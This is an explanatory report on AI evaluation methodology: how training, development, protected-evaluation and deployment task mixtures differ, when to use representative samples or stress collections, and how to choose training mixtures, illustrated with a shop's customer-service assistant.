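# Task distributions for training, development, protected evaluation and deployment, and when to use representative sampling or stress testing

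## The four task distributions and the two kinds of test

A task distribution, or mixture, lists the kinds of task in a collection and the share of each. Anyone who builds and deploys an AI system deals with four of them: the tasks the model learns from, the tasks its developers use to improve it, the tasks they hold back for a final assessment, and the tasks users bring to it. The four often differ, sometimes by accident and sometimes for good reason. The same system may fail on one task in seven in one collection and one in twenty in another.

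Suppose an online shop wants an AI assistant to answer its customers. Each task is one conversation, from the customer's first message until the customer leaves or a member of staff takes over. The shop counts a conversation as a failure if the assistant gives false information, takes a wrong action such as refunding the wrong order, or carries on when it should have called in staff. The definitions of task and failure affect every number that follows. If the shop counted messages instead of conversations, it would get a different failure rate from the same assistant, because troubled conversations tend to run long.

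In 60% of the shop's conversations, the customer asks where an order is. Another 25% are about returns, 14% are about disputed charges, and 1% are reports of a dangerous product, such as an overheating battery.

### What each distribution is for

The training mixture is the task distribution the model learns from. It determines what the model is taught and how much of each kind of task it sees. The shop has many order queries on file, but the assistant quickly learns to handle them, so its developers make only a fifth of the training examples order queries and another fifth danger reports.

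The development set consists of tasks that the developers run repeatedly to decide which version to keep, which settings to use and which faults to repair next. They fill it mainly with returns, disputes and danger reports, because if 60% of it were order queries, most of each run would consist of conversations that nearly always end well.

The protected evaluation consists of tasks that the developers keep out of training and development and use only to assess the finished system. They use the result to decide whether to release the assistant and what to promise about it. The result is useful only while the tasks stay isolated, because leakage, meaning any route by which information about these tasks shapes the system, usually inflates the score.

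The deployment distribution is the set of tasks the system will meet in its intended use, with their frequencies. The shop can narrow it, for example by sending every disputed charge to staff, but customers determine the rest. The shop needs this distribution to decide whether the assistant is good enough for the job and to estimate how many failures a week it must plan for. The distribution is specific to a use rather than a model, so a second shop that licensed the same assistant but sold mostly furniture could face quite different frequencies.

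Other documents often use "validation" for one of these stages, but they disagree about which. Machine-learning engineers use it to mean tuning, which is done with a development set, while device regulators use it to mean proof that a product is fit for its intended use. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, notes the two meanings and advises companies not to call tuning "validation" when they apply to sell a device. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reported that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), gives the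 same warning.

The EU's AI Act uses "validation" the way engineers do. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, tie "validation data" to tuning and keep "testing data" for the independent check before a product goes on sale. A company that sells one device on both sides of the Atlantic therefore has to use the word in two senses. To avoid this problem, this report uses "development set" and "protected evaluation" instead of "validation" from here on.

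### Two meanings of "separate"

Developers who say their test data are separate from their training data may mean that the two sets share no items or that they have different proportions of task types, and either can be true without the other.

In the textbook procedure, a developer randomly splits a dataset in two, usually with 70% for training and 30% for testing (*Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, 2022). No item appears in both parts, and because chance alone decides where each item goes, both parts contain the same mixture of items apart from sampling noise. The textbook chapter *Generalization* states the underlying assumption that training and test data come independently from identical distributions. Without some such assumption, nothing learned from one distribution is guaranteed to hold on another. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine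 Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Developers may do anything they like with the training set, and the resulting models are ranked by their performance on the test set.

Suppose the shop splits last year's chat logs this way. The test part measures how well the assistant handles conversations like last year's. If the shop has since started selling electric scooters, the test set still shares no items with the training set, but its proportions no longer match those of current conversations.

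An experiment in *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) creates this situation on purpose. The experimenters sort a dataset into two bins, A and B, by a chosen feature. They draw both the training set and the test set with *k*% of cases from bin A and the rest from bin B, then reverse the percentages for a third set that stands in for production. They try values of *k* from 10 to 90 in steps of ten, leaving out 50, where the two mixes would be the same. If *k* were 90 and a model failed on 4% of cases in bin A and 20% in bin B, its failure rate would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6% on the test set and 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.4% in production. The test set would understate the production failure rate by a factor of about three, even though the developers had kept the items in each set separate.

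### One system, several scores

The same arithmetic works for any number of task types. Let *w*ₖ be the share of type *k* in a collection, and *r*ₖ the system's failure rate on that type. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all types, of share times failure rate:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

The shares add up to 1, so *R* is a weighted average and lies between the failure rates of the system's best and worst types. A tester can get any value in that range by choosing the shares. If a test has shares *v*ₖ where real use has *w*ₖ, the test overstates the failure rate by the sum of (*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ) × *r*ₖ. If the sum is negative, the test understates the failure rate. The error is zero if the two sets of shares match, or if the system fails equally often on every type.

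Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report on testing systems such as obstacle detectors for trains, gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It gets cats right 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time, and its maker has promised a customer in Germany 90% accuracy. The customer hires two testers, who each pick 1,000 pictures. The first tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The second uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both measurements are correct, but only the first meets the promised 90%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the accuracy is (4 × 95% + 3 × 85%) / 7 = 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares.

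The same is true of the shop's numbers. The table lists the failure rate for each kind of conversation and its share of three mixtures. The bottom row gives the same assistant's expected failure rate on new conversations from each mixture.

| Kind of conversation | Failure rate | Share in training | Share in development set | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 2% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
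| Returns | 6% | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Disputed charges | 15% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| Danger reports | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate | | 12.7% | 14.0% | 5.1% |

A manager who took the 14.0% for a forecast would expect far too many failures, but the number is good for comparing one version with the next. Such comparisons still need care, because the mixture of queries can change which version has the lower failure rate. Suppose a second version of the assistant fails on 1% of order queries, 6% of returns, 13% of disputes and 45% of danger reports. It does worse than the first version on the development set (16.1% against 14.0%) but better in deployment (4.4% against 5.1%). In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review 257 papers from four decades of language-processing research. One of the field's recurring complaints, they report, is that rankings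 shift with the makeup of the test set.

The formula is exact for any one collection, but applying the type rates *r*ₖ to another collection assumes that tasks of the same type, such as returns, are equally hard in both. Wiesbrock's remedy is to keep dividing the types until the system is equally likely to fail on any two samples from the same type. Wiesbrock concedes that hardly anyone has the capacity to do this systematically, and recommends dividing as finely as is practical.

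In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) found that random splits of language data make models look better than they are. Even when they biased the splits as heavily as they could, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones, the splits often understated the errors on newly collected text of the same general sort. Getting the known proportions right therefore does not make old data equivalent to new data. They recommend using several independently collected test sets or, failing that, several biased splits.

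*Splytters* (2026), which describes a software library for making such splits, reports that a standard classifier scored 98% on a random split of a toy dataset and between 59% and 91% on five splits that make the test data less like the training data. Each split also changes the training data, so the scores presumably come from several refitted classifiers, which makes them weaker evidence about what happens to one finished system when its tasks change.

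### Must the training mixture match deployment?

The shop's training mixture deliberately differs from real use, which some writers and regulators appear to forbid. Wiesbrock argues that training data should be as complete and representative as test data because imbalanced training data lead to systematic distortions. IMDRF wants the data for training, tuning and final testing to all represent everything the model can be expected to encounter in clinical use. For high-risk systems in the EU, the AI Act's data rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 10*) legally require all these data sets to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose.

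"Representative" covers two demands here: coverage, meaning that every kind of task appears, and proportion, meaning that each kind appears as often as it does in use. IMDRF's phrase "full spectrum" of data reads mostly as a demand for coverage, which a training mixture with one-fifth danger reports meets better than a mixture with one-hundredth. Article 10 also allows some flexibility, since a combination of data sets may meet the standard together. It still constrains the developer of a high-risk system, who should be able to explain how any skew in the training mixture serves the intended purpose.

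The formula for estimating the failure rate requires correct proportions, either in the sample or in the weights. No such formula applies to training. The developers have to find out by experiment whether extra danger reports only make the assistant better at handling danger reports or also make it treat a late parcel as a danger.

### Representative samples and stress collections

The second version of the shop's assistant had a lower failure rate than the first on the deployment mixture, but it mishandled nearly half of all danger reports. In a week of 10,000 conversations, the second version would produce 437 failures and 45 mishandled danger reports, compared with 510 and 30 for the first. The shop needs two kinds of test because the overall failure rate counts a wrong delivery date and an ignored battery fire as one failure each.

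A representative sample is a set of cases drawn from the deployment distribution with known selection probabilities. These probabilities can be unequal, as long as the tester weights the results to correct for the differences. The tester can then use the sample to estimate the deployment failure rate, which is the share of cases in actual use on which the system fails.

A stress collection is a set of cases that the tester chooses because they are rare, difficult or harmful to get wrong, rather than in proportion to how often they occur in use. It provides evidence about the conditional failure rate, which is the share of cases the system fails among those meeting a stated condition. For the shop, the condition might be that the customer is reporting a danger.

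Neither kind of test can replace the other. An equal-chance sample of 1,000 conversations contains about ten danger reports. If the assistant's failure rate on these doubled from 30% to 60%, its overall failure rate would rise only from 5.1% to 5.4%, which is less than the chance variation in a sample that size. In 200 deliberately collected danger reports, the same change would produce roughly 120 failures instead of 60. But the shop couldn't use those 200 conversations to estimate how many of next week's 10,000 will go wrong. If the testers wrote the nastiest reports they could think of, the test would show that such failures happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen in ordinary danger reports.

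Wiesbrock argues almost entirely for representative testing. He says a single counterexample does not show that an AI system is defective, since counterexamples can always be found and one misclassification in 10,000 may be acceptable. He also objects that methods that spread test cases evenly over combinations of features produce results that don't reflect where the system will be used. This argument is right for accuracy figures, as the cats and dogs example shows, but not for every purpose of testing, because whether one error in 10,000 is acceptable depends on what the error is. Wiesbrock also grants that catalogues of situations without frequencies have worked well for finding unusual cases.

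Dhar and colleagues list the choice between typical inputs and deliberate probing among 22 recurring concerns in their field. They conclude from the literature that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. A shop needs the representative sample to work out how many staff to keep on the phones, and the stress collection to find out what the assistant tells a customer whose scooter is smoking.

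A protected evaluation can include both a representative sample and a stress test, with separate results for each. "Protected" describes who has seen the cases and how they used them, while "representative" and "stress" describe how the tester chose them. Developers can also keep stress cases in the development set and work on them daily, as long as the protected evaluation uses different ones.

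## Describing the tasks the system will meet in use

To forecast how often its assistant will fail, the shop has to know what share of its conversations each kind makes up. Before measuring those shares, it has to decide which conversations to count. Next month's conversations in English are a different population from next year's in five languages.

### Stating the intended use

The shop should write down the intended use before it draws any test cases. If it waits for the results, it can lower the failure rate simply by deciding that the conversations that went badly were never part of the intended use. A short specification might look like this:

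| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Private customers who write through the website or the app |
| Tasks | Order queries, returns, disputed charges, danger reports |
| Tools | Looking up orders; issuing refunds of up to £50 |
| Languages | English and Polish |
| Period | January to March 2027 |
| Exclusions | Orders from businesses, which go to staff |

Each line affects the mixture, the failure rates or both. For example, there are more returns in January than in June, and a new tool gives the system new ways to fail. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), contrasts a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy with a more autonomous system that processes the wrong refund or falsely claims to have acted. The paper advises testers to access the system the way users do and to reproduce its tools,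 filters and memory of earlier sessions.

Exclusions can change the failure rate considerably. If the shop sent every disputed charge to staff, the assistant's failure rate on the remaining conversations would be 3.5% instead of 5.1%. The shop may quote the lower figure only if the routing works, because any dispute that reaches the assistant is still part of the deployment distribution.

### The operational profile

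Engineers who tested telephone software faced the same problem decades ago. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) uses the term "operational profile" for a list of a program's inputs with their relative frequencies. In their method, testers first define failure, draw up an operational profile and set a target failure rate. They then choose test cases in proportion to the profile, record how long the program runs between failures, and stop when a statistical model gives them enough confidence that the program meets the target.

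Slides by Musa (1999) include part of a profile for a telephone call-forwarding service. Answered voice calls for subscribers without a pager account for 18% of the service's operations, unanswered ones for 17%, and fax calls for 15%.

Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial on Musa's method, builds a profile in five steps:

1. List everyone and everything that can start an operation, including administrators and other computer systems.
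2. List the operations that each of them starts.
3. Have experts check the list.
4. Find out how often each operation occurs.
5. Divide each rate by the total to get probabilities.

A typical profile has between 20 and several hundred operations, and each takes about half an hour of staff time. The shop's profile is very short by comparison, with only four kinds of conversation. The shop could start expanding it by splitting returns into unwanted, damaged and late ones.

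Testers need to know how often each kind of task occurs in use because a program can contain many faults and still rarely fail. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

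A reliability figure also applies only to the operational profile it was measured under. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives the example of a program with three sections of ten lines each, which always runs the first section and then takes one of two branches. If testers send 99% of their runs down one branch and users later divide evenly between the two, Bishop's upper bound on the failure probability rises by a factor of 17, because half the runs now take a branch that the testers hardly exercised. If the testers had split their runs evenly, the bound would not have risen, even if users later favoured one branch by 99 to 1.

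Bishop assumes that each fault is in one section of code. Neural networks have no such sections, so the factor of 17 does not apply to AI systems. Zhao extends the general point to language models, arguing that testers should assess a model's reliability for specified users.

Language models also make a profile harder to write. Fax calls are much alike, but customers can ask where an order is in many ways, and Zhao notes that new wording can change a model's behaviour even when the task stays the same. The shop therefore needs a collection of real conversations for each kind of task, because a single template would miss this variation.

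### Choosing what to count

Suppose the shop adds an agent that sorts out complicated orders over many steps. On a typical day the system handles 900 one-turn chats and 100 agent sessions of 50 turns each, where a turn is one input to the model and its response. Agent work is 10% of sessions but 85% of turns (5,000 out of 5,900). The table also weights the same day by time and by money, using invented figures for both.

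| What the shop counts | Chats | Agent sessions | Agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Turns | 900 | 5,000 | 85% |
| Running time (1 minute per chat, 30 per agent session) | 900 min | 3,000 min | 77% |
| Value of the orders (£20 per chat, £80 per agent session) | £18,000 | £8,000 | 31% |

The failure rate also depends on whether the shop counts turns or sessions. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 1% of turns, independently, and one mistake spoils a session. A one-turn chat then fails 1% of the time, but a 50-turn agent session fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Over the whole day, the system fails on 1% of turns and almost 5% of sessions. In practice, turns within a session are not independent, since an early mistake can cause later ones and an agent can sometimes notice and repair its errors. The shop should therefore measure the session failure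 rate directly instead of calculating it from turns.

Musa and Ackerman measure use in execution time, because software can't fail when it isn't running. Williams also allows "natural units" such as telephone calls, transactions or pages of output. For language models, Zhao lists failures per task, conversation, response, token or hour, and asks testers to choose a unit that suits the service. Testers must also decide where a task begins and ends, and how to count tasks that users abandon or that go to staff.

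Which unit to use depends on the decision. The shop should count sessions when planning how many staff it needs for failed conversations, because a customer whose session fails needs one call back, however many turns went wrong. An engineer who wants to know how often the model chooses a wrong step would count turns. Running time suits a system that works continuously, such as one that monitors a warehouse for fires.

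Weighting by value gives the share of money in failed cases, which is useful to an insurer or a finance department. Someone has to assign each case a monetary value, and a convenient choice can mislead. If the shop used order value, a smoking £15 battery would count for less than a late sofa. Musa and Ackerman instead count failures and group them into severity classes, so readers can see the serious ones separately.

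### Where the frequencies come from

Recent logs of the same product are usually the best source, because they record what users asked and how often. Williams suggests looking first for field data from an earlier release or a similar system, and treats estimates as a last resort.

Logs still miss some customers. A customer who found last year's chatbot useless may have stopped writing to it, and one with a smoking battery may have phoned instead, so the shop should also count its telephone calls. Logs are also limited by what the old product allowed. If customers had to choose from a menu, the logs won't include the other requests they will type into a free-text box.

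A company without logs can use public collections of conversations. One of the largest, WildChat, contains a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Its collectors offered free access to the models in exchange for consent to use the data (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*). OpenAI has used WildChat alongside its own logs to forecast how new models would behave. WildChat leaves out people who would not share their conversations, and contains none of the shop's customers, order records or tools.

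Public test sets are a poorer substitute for user traffic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a common measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts have an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A measure based on meaning gives nearly the same result. The test prompts might still resemble what real attackers send, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

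If the product has no users yet, its makers can survey the people they expect to use it. A survey can reach people who appear in no log and show roughly how many want help with returns. It will miss events that nobody anticipates, such as an overheating battery, and it will not show how people phrase their requests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave volunteers a written description of an illness and asked them to consult a chatbot about it. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, even though the volunteers had the whole description.

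Experts can estimate the frequencies when no data exist. Williams recommends the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the others' answers and revise their own. For complicated settings, such as a railway line in all weathers, Wiesbrock asks experts only for simple frequencies, such as how often it snows, and for rules about how one condition affects another. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for combinations of these conditions. The experts don't have to estimate thousands of joint probabilities, but the model can't include a situation none of them thought of.

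Since these estimates may be well off, the shop should try a range of values. Moving a share *d* of conversations from order queries to type *k* changes the overall failure rate by *d* × (*r*ₖ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ is the failure rate on order queries. If the shop's experts estimate that disputed charges make up 10% to 20% of conversations, the overall failure rate lies between 4.6% and 5.9%. If they estimate that danger reports make up 0.5% to 2%, the overall rate ranges only from 5.0% to 5.4%, but the number of mishandled danger reports in 10,000 conversations ranges from 15 to 60. To plan staffing, the shop should therefore first get a better estimate of the share of disputes, while for safety it needs a better count of danger reports.

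Some developers with a small collection of test conversations have a language model write more. Singapore AISI advises them to have experts check the generated conversations and to compare them with real user logs, so developers still need to start collecting logs as soon as the first users arrive.

### How the distribution drifts

A profile describes past tasks, but the shop wants to know about next month's. By then, the share of each kind of task can shift, for example if scooters bring in more danger reports. Tasks of one kind can also become easier or harder, for example if a new courier uses tracking codes that the assistant misreads. New counts from the logs correct the shares, but correcting the failure rates requires new test cases.

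To measure how much real prompts differ, Seegmiller and Preum divided the English prompts in WildChat into 12 periods, nine locations and eight groups of users, based on how early the users started and how much they wrote. They compared the sets with MAUVE, a measure that approaches 0 as two collections of text become more different. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between locations, so over about a year, prompts differed much more by location than by date. A company that expands into a new country should therefore be wary of its old profile, even one that is only weeks old.

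The two researchers also trained small language models on one set of prompts and tested them on another, in 192 combinations. For each combination, they trained a second copy of the model on data that matched the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which copy gave better answers. The mismatched model lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. These figures are not failure rates, because a loss means only that GPT-4o judged the other answer better. They are also indirect evidence about a finished system whose users change, because they come from models trained on the wrong prompts.

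In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested finished systems, running 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated items, the oldest from 1999. The tasks include sorting patents into classes, answering biomedical questions and rating the severity of software flaws. For each model and dataset, they calculated a score for every year and, for ten of the datasets, every month. They then predicted each period's score using only the scores from earlier periods.

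Predictions got worse as the scores used to make them got older. The table gives the average error of four methods, in percentage points. The average of all earlier periods represents the usual practice of pooling a benchmark's items regardless of date.

| Method of prediction | Error for next year | Error for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier periods | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest period only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
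| Exponential smoothing, which gives recent periods more weight | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a general forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

For yearly scores, using only the latest year works almost as well as the most sophisticated method. For monthly scores, combining several recent months works better than using only the latest, presumably because one month's score is noisy.

The errors were much larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The average of all earlier months missed the next month's score by 15.5 points, and the latest month alone missed it by 8.5. Part of this could be due to leakage, since models may have seen the older problems in training. But when Thomas and colleagues used only problems published after each model's training data ended, using the latest month instead of the average still reduced the error by 39%.

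Old scores can also lead a buyer to the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, a buyer who went by the average score over all earlier years would have picked Llama 3.1 70B in each of 11 years, although Qwen3 32B in its reasoning mode did best in 10 of them. Better forecasts do not always lead to better choices, since relying on the latest month improved the monthly forecasts but made the choice of model slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from reducing forecast errors that were common to all the models.

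Thomas and colleagues studied datasets that each hold one kind of task, not the traffic of any product. Their results therefore concern changes in difficulty within a kind of task, and changes in the share of each kind would be an additional effect. Testers also can't apply a standard correction for the age of the material, because two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer material when matching citations to scientific papers but better on newer material when answering questions about the news.

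The shop can act on these findings with little effort by storing the date of every test case, drawing most cases from recent months and reporting results by month. If trade is seasonal, though, last January's conversations may be a better guide to this January than December's.

### What a record of conversations leaves out

A test can use the right tasks in the right proportions and still misrepresent deployment, because the result may depend on what people do with the answers. Bean and colleagues measured this in a trial that assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source. Participants read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

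The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so only about 34% of the time, worse than the control group. The drop was smaller for choosing the right course of action, from 56% to 44%.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split the 61-point fall into parts by changing one feature of the test at a time:

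| Test condition | Success rate | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query, and the model answers once | 95% | |
| Patients write the query, and the model answers once | 83% | 12 |
| Patients and the model converse over several turns | 64% | 19 |
| Patients give the final answer themselves | 34% | 30 |

They attribute the first 31 points to task assumptions, which are about whether the test's prompts and responses resemble those in use. A tester can check these with conversation data alone, and can remove the error by building a test from patients' own messages and longer conversations. They attribute the other 30 points to outcome assumptions, which are about what happens beyond the conversation. The benchmark treated the model's answer as the final decision, but in the trial the patient decided. A tester has to observe what people do to check an outcome assumption.

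Raman and colleagues point out that the split between 12 and 19 depends on the order of the changes. Introducing longer conversations before patients' wording might have given different numbers, though the same total of 31. They calculated the 30 points by subtraction, so that figure includes anything else that differed between the last two conditions. It also comes from one trial, with models from 2024 and people imagining an illness, and the researchers offer it as an illustration.

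Direct observations from the trial suggest a large loss at the last step, when participants went from the models' suggestions to their own answers. The models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but only about half as many participants named one afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions participants named were correct only slightly more often.

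Simulated users did not reproduce the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time. The simulation's results were also unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult, so it would not have helped a developer find those scenarios.

The shop's records end with the chat, so it counts the assistant as successful if the assistant tells a customer to unplug a smoking scooter and move it outside. The shop would have to call some customers afterwards to learn whether they understood the advice and followed it.

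## Choosing a training mixture that differs from deployment

The shop's developers made danger reports one in five of the training examples. If they had copied the deployment shares, a batch of 100 training conversations would have contained, on average, about 60 order queries and one danger report, and 37% of batches would have contained no danger reports. The assistant would have kept training on order queries long after it had stopped improving on them. Copying the deployment shares also takes no account of how much the assistant can learn from each example. It may learn as much from one danger report in which a member of staff explains the safety rules as from dozens in which the customer only gets a refund.

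### Diminishing returns on common tasks

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. The student's error rate in each subject is 1 divided by the hours spent on it. If the student matches the exam's proportions and spends 90 hours on European history and 10 on Chinese, the overall error rate is 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2%. With 75 hours and 25 hours, it is 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%, a fifth lower. Taking 15 hours from European history raises its error rate only slightly, while adding them to Chinese history cuts its error rate by more than half.

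The best split depends on how quickly errors fall as training examples are added. If all kinds of task are equally hard, and the error rate on each falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᵃ, where *n* is the number of examples of that kind, the best training share is proportional to the deployment share raised to the power 1/(*a* + 1). For *a* = 1, as in the exam, this is the square root. For the shop's deployment shares of 60%, 25%, 14% and 1%, the square-root rule gives training shares of 44%, 29%, 21% and 6%, and about 24% fewer failures than copying the deployment shares. The shop's four kinds are not equally hard, so these training shares are only a starting point.

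When learning is slower, the gain can be much smaller. With *a* = ½, the student should spend 81 hours on European history, and the error rate falls only from 12.65% to 12.29%. But the gain grows when there are many rare kinds. For one kind with 70% of the traffic, 99 rare ones sharing the rest, and *a* = 0.28, Medvedev and colleagues calculate that the best mixture takes about 25% fewer examples to reach the same error rate as copying the deployment mixture.

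### Deriving the best mixture

In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) works out the best mixture for a simpler learner, which masters a situation completely after one example and knows nothing about situations it has not seen. Let *p*ₖ be the share of situation *k* in deployment, *π*ₖ its share in training, *K* the number of situations and *D* the number of training examples. The developer can choose *π*ₖ but not *p*ₖ.

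Each training example is an independent draw, so the probability that situation *k* never comes up is (1 − *π*ₖ)ᴰ. If it never comes up, the learner will fail every time it meets that situation in use. The expected learning level, meaning the probability that the learner has mastered the next situation it meets in deployment, is therefore

*L* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ)ᴰ

Raising *π*ₖ slightly increases *L* at a rate of *D* × *p*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ)ᴰ⁻¹. If this rate were higher for one situation than for another, the developer could do better by moving some training share from the second to the first. At the best mixture, the rate must therefore be equal for all situations that get a share:

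*p*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ)ᴰ⁻¹ = constant

It follows that 1 − *π*ₖ is proportional to *h*ₖ = (1/*p*ₖ)^(1/(*D* − 1)). Since the *K* training shares add up to 1, the *K* values of 1 − *π*ₖ add up to *K* − 1, and the solution is

*π*ₖ = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *h*ₖ / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₖ₌ᴋ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all *K* situations. If the formula gives a negative share for the rarest situation, the developer leaves that situation out and repeats the calculation with the others.

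Novikov works through an example with four situations that make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of deployment. For *D* = 2, *h*ₖ is 1/*p*ₖ, or 2, 3.33, 6.67 and 20. The formula gives the rarest situation a training share of 1 − 3 × 20/32, which is negative, so it is excluded. When the formula is applied to the remaining three, the 15% situation also gets a negative share and is excluded. The other two get shares of 1 − 2/5.33 = 62.5% and 1 − 3.33/5.33 = 37.5%. The table compares this best mixture with copying the deployment shares and with giving every situation a quarter.

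| Training examples | *L* when copying deployment | *L* with equal shares | *L* with the best mixture | Shares in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.438 | 0.613 | 62.5%, 37.5%, 0%, 0% |
| 5 | 0.829 | 0.763 | 0.842 | 42.7%, 34.8%, 22.5%, 0% |
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 28.9%, 27.0%, 24.3%, 19.8% |

With two examples, copying the deployment shares does better than using equal shares, because the learner can master at most two situations and they should be the common ones. The best mixture then gives common situations an even larger share than deployment does. With 20 examples, equal shares do better. A learner trained on the deployment shares has almost certainly seen the two most common situations, but has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never having seen the rarest, which accounts for three quarters of its remaining failures. Equal shares reduce the chance of missing any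 given situation to 0.3%. Equal shares overtake copying between eight and nine examples, and as the number of examples *D* grows further, the best mixture approaches equal shares whatever the deployment distribution.

Novikov concludes that a developer with a small budget should ignore rare situations, contrary to the common practice of including at least a few examples of everything. But a slightly larger budget can change that conclusion. At *D* = 5, the formula gives the 5% situation a share of −1.3%, so it is left out, but a slightly larger budget would make its share positive.

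Medvedev and colleagues analysed the same kind of learner a year earlier, for cases with at least as many situations as training examples. They show that the choice of mixture can change how fast the learner improves. If the frequency of the *k*-th most common situation falls in proportion to 1/*k*^1.5, the error rate falls as 1/*D*^(1/3) when the developer copies deployment and as 1/*D*^(1/2) with the best mixture. Halving the error rate therefore takes eight times as many examples with the deployment mixture, but only four times as many with the best one.

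### Weighting situations by harm

The learning level *L* counts every failure equally, so at *D* = 5 the best mixture leaves out the 5% situation even if that situation is a battery fire. A developer can correct this by multiplying each *p*ₖ by the harm a failure in that situation causes and using the products in the same formula.

If a failure in the 5% situation is ten times as serious as any other failure, the four weights become 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.50. The next table shows our calculation, which is not in Novikov's paper. The optimal training share for the 5% situation rises from 0 to about 33%, the same as for the most common situation.

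| Mixture at *D* = 5 | Training shares | Expected failure rate | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the failure rate | 43%, 35%, 22%, 0% | 16% | 0.61 |
| Best for harm | 33%, 24%, 10%, 33% | 24% | 0.30 |

Harm is measured in units of one ordinary failure. The second mixture halves the expected harm but leads to 50% more failures, because the learner fails more often in common situations. A developer who reported only the overall failure rate would see the safer mixture as worse.

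The same reasoning applies to the shop, where order queries are 60 times as common as danger reports. If a mishandled danger report does 60 times as much harm as a wrong delivery date, the two kinds carry equal weight and should get equal training shares in this model. The shop has to estimate the relative harm itself and should try several values, because the shares can be sensitive to this estimate.

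### What the model leaves out

Novikov states that the model leaves out transfer of skills between situations, interference between skills, and generalisation. A real assistant that learns to read tracking numbers while handling order queries can use that skill when handling returns. If common tasks teach skills that rare tasks also need, the common tasks should perhaps get a larger share of the training mixture than the formula gives them.

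Medvedev and colleagues analyse one type of transfer between kinds of task that doesn't change the best training mixture. In their model, the error on each kind of task has two parts, one that shrinks with the total number of examples and one that shrinks only with examples of that kind. The total number of examples is the same for every mixture, so the mixture affects only the second part. The result doesn't hold if some kinds of task teach more transferable skills than others, which Medvedev and colleagues note is probably usual in practice.

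Two further assumptions are easier to relax. If the learner needs several examples to master a situation, the formula for the probability of mastering it changes, but Novikov says the method of proof still works. If the learner can forget, rare situations need regular repetition, and leaving them out is no longer optimal.

When applying the formula, the shop should count each combination of product, fault and customer request as a separate situation. Returns alone include hundreds of these combinations, and many will be missing even from a large training set. If there were only four situations and 10,000 training examples, any reasonable mixture would cover them all. The formula would recommend nearly equal shares, but the choice of mixture would make little difference.

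### Examples that carry more information

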